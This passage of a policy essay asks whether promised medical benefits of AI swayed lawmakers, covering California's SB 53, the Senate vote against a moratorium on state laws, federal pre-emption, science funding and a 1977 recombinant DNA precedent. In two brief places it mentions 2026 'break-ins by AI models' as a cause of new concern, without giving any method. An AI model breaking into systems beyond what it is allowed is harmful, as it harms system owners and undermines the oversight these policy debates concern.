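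In a California State Senate press release, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill, said he was "still passionate about the potential for AI to save lives" through science and medicine, but he wanted a law "with real teeth".

The signing of SB 53 a year later helps show what had mattered to Newsom. Company leaders were by then making larger claims about cures, and Newsom still wanted California's AI industry to grow. But the new bill was much less demanding, with no outside audits and no ban on risky releases. Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice had also recommended more openness from developers and a system for reporting incidents. He could now say that California was protecting the public while its industry kept thriving.

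This suggests that the content of the bills mattered more than any change in Newsom's view of AI's benefits. It also weakens the idea that a promise of great benefits makes politicians refuse all binding rules, since Newsom accepted rules he thought the industry could tolerate. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did much the same in December 2025, when she signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

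### The 99 to 1 vote

The debate over the moratorium on state AI laws set promised benefits against regulation more directly. Supporters had put the moratorium in President Trump's budget bill and tied it to federal grants for broadband. A week before the vote, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, still expected some version to survive. He told Axios that the way to lead in AI was to avoid "a heavy hand of government".

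Their opponents talked about particular people state laws protected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material, according to the magazine Reason. Rand Paul objected that the federal government would prevent states from experimenting. Hawley called the plan "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors out there". Other Republican critics mentioned deepfake videos and lost jobs, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

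Seventeen Republican governors rejected the moratorium even though they agreed with its supporters that American leadership in AI was desirable. In a letter, they supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but could not accept a provision that took away "states' powers to protect our citizens", according to Hub City Radio's *Governor Rhoden and colleagues urge Congress to remove AI provision*.

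On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The count makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Blackburn had briefly agreed to a shorter moratorium with exceptions, but once she withdrew her support, the plan was almost certain to fail and its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. Even Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), Hung calls the result "a clear rejection" of the attempt at a ten-year moratorium. That is fair for this version, but many of the senators who voted to remove it still wanted some kind of pre-emption.

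The vote is a poor test of whether the prospect of cures persuades senators, because supporters of the moratorium relied mostly on innovation and competition with China. But it does show that a general promise of progress can be hard to defend against harms that voters can picture. Nobody could name a patient whom the moratorium would have cured, while a senator from Tennessee could name musicians protected from AI imitation by a state law.

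### Pre-emption by other routes

Supporters of a moratorium tried again in late 2025, when the White House wanted to add one to the annual defence bill. Thune told the Washington Examiner that he doubted this would work because "both sides are kind of dug in". Congress left it out. Hawley welcomed the result, but told Fox News he agreed that Congress should create a single national standard. He said it could start by banning chatbots for minors, which was probably not the kind of rule the industry had hoped for.

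Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December. Its stated aim was to promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains", as quoted by Manes in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Curbing Onerous State AI Laws*. The order also let agencies consider withholding some grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with his policy. Bloomberg Government called it a policy win for technology leaders who had pressed for pre-emption.

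Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI Act, which covered high-stakes uses such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement completely within another three days, according to Jung in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). State lawmakers then moved to replace the act with a narrower one.

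Supporters of acceleration won more in a few weeks of litigation than in a year of trying to pass a moratorium. They did so without persuading Congress or the public that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The case concerned a law on particular uses of AI, so it probably had little effect on the pace of frontier development.

In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for a national law. Blackburn offered a much longer bill based on it, saying that Congress should protect Americans and "unleash AI innovation", but her colleagues had taken no real action on it, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Blackburn had helped to defeat the moratorium because she wanted national protections in place first. That helps explain her change of position on pre-emption, which she could have made without being impressed by new benefits.

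### Federal money for science

Medical and scientific benefits have most clearly influenced research programmes. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD to build two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery. They were to support research on fusion, national defence and cancer, according to Roytburg in *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (2025). The following month Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which would connect the data and supercomputers of federal laboratories to speed up research with AI.

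Rounds and Heinrich's MedShield Act would create a national programme to use AI to prepare for and respond to pandemics (Dakota War College's *Rounds Reintroduces Legislation to Leverage Artificial Intelligence for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2025)). They reintroduced it in 2025 after an earlier version failed to pass, so support in both parties has not made even a defensive use of AI easy to enact.

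The Trump administration promoted medical AI after proposing to cut funding for cancer research. In September 2025 Trump signed an order on AI and childhood cancer, and his health department doubled annual funding for a childhood cancer data programme to $100 million. The administration had asked Congress to cut the National Cancer Institute's budget by about $2.7 billion.

The cancer scientist Trey Ideker also told Roytburg that the government should invest "just as heavily" in collecting and linking patient data as in computing power. He wanted the Energy Department to connect its new computers to ADAPT, a federal programme that gathers data on how patients respond to cancer drugs. The government might have begun with the data if it had mainly wanted cures, and its decision to begin with the computers makes more sense if it also wanted to lead the world in computing.

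These programmes do not require looser rules for frontier developers, and officials can support both research and regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department, which promises to help cure cancer with supercomputers, to run their proposed tests for dangers in advanced AI. Having both roles might give the department useful expertise, but it might also make the department reluctant to criticise companies it depends on for its research.

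### The change of tone in autumn 2026

In September 2026, shortly after that summer's break-ins by AI models, the heads of several AI companies were warning about their own technology. Thune, who had wanted light-touch regulation the previous year, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He later said "I do think that the threats are real", and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

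Trump sounded more hostile in public, calling the issue a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said AI companies could slow down if they wished, but the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state laws, disagreed with the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress could then turn some of its rules into law (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

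None of the lawmakers quoted by Roll Call cited the melanoma vaccine, or any other medical benefit, as a reason to reject new rules, although the vaccine's success had been in the news for about a month. This is only one article, and lawmakers may have made the argument elsewhere. But leading Republicans had an obvious chance to make the medical case against a moratorium, and Johnson cited China instead.

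Several bills had support from both parties, though none had enough to pass. The Senate draft's duty of care would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. By the end of the month, only a measure on electricity costs seemed likely to pass before the elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

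The administration chose voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump had said in November that he did not mind guardrails, but he continued to oppose what he called "robust regulation".

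This change was a move towards more oversight, so warnings and accidents explain it better than benefits do. Mythos Preview, the year's most impressive defensive application, likewise made officials more interested in seeing new models before their release. A model that is very useful for defence also looks dangerous in the wrong hands, so demonstrating its benefits can strengthen the case for controls.

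The November elections changed Congress but not the president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño expects the new members to want strict rules and hopes that the threat of a veto will produce lighter ones. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. Even a popular safety bill could therefore fail, and that would not show that lawmakers had put cures ahead of safety.

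Concern about China does not always lead lawmakers to oppose regulation. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wanted to race China and also to regulate frontier models the way aircraft or nuclear weapons are regulated, according to Gioino in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026).

### Britain and the international summits

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the development of the most powerful AI models. In January 2025 it published a plan for AI-driven growth, and its announcement mentioned hospitals already using AI to diagnose breast cancer more quickly. The government did not introduce the promised bill that year. Reports attributed the delay to a copyright dispute and the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Ministers used health benefits to promote AI adoption, but those benefits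 do not seem to have been the main reason for the delay.

The names of the international AI summits reflect a similar change of emphasis. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit, and the countries there warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and he included health care, jobs and national security among AI's benefits. A year later, Delhi's AI Impact Summit put more emphasis on development and wider access, though safety remained one of its themes.

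New hosts and a new American president explain much of the summits' change of tone. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. The hope of medical progress was not new, since the governments at Bletchley had already praised AI's potential in health and science. None of the summits produced a binding treaty on frontier models, so the change of tone did not remove any international rules.

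### Recombinant DNA in 1977

Scientists have used a medical result in a dispute over regulation before. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to control research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. That November, Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the biochemist Paul Berg told a Senate subcommittee that researchers had made bacteria produce somatostatin, a human hormone. None of the bills became law.

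The hormone probably helped their opponents, but it came too late to be the main cause. Senator Edward Kennedy had withdrawn support for his own bill in September. Scientists had been lobbying for months, and new evidence suggested that the weakened bacteria they used were unlikely to start an epidemic. The NIH also had safety rules for the research it funded, so some of the work would be regulated even without a new law.

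Somatostatin came from the technique that the bills would have restricted, but the melanoma vaccine did not come from a frontier model. The safety evidence in 1977 was also making researchers less worried about their bacteria, while the break-ins of 2026 gave AI developers new reasons for concern.
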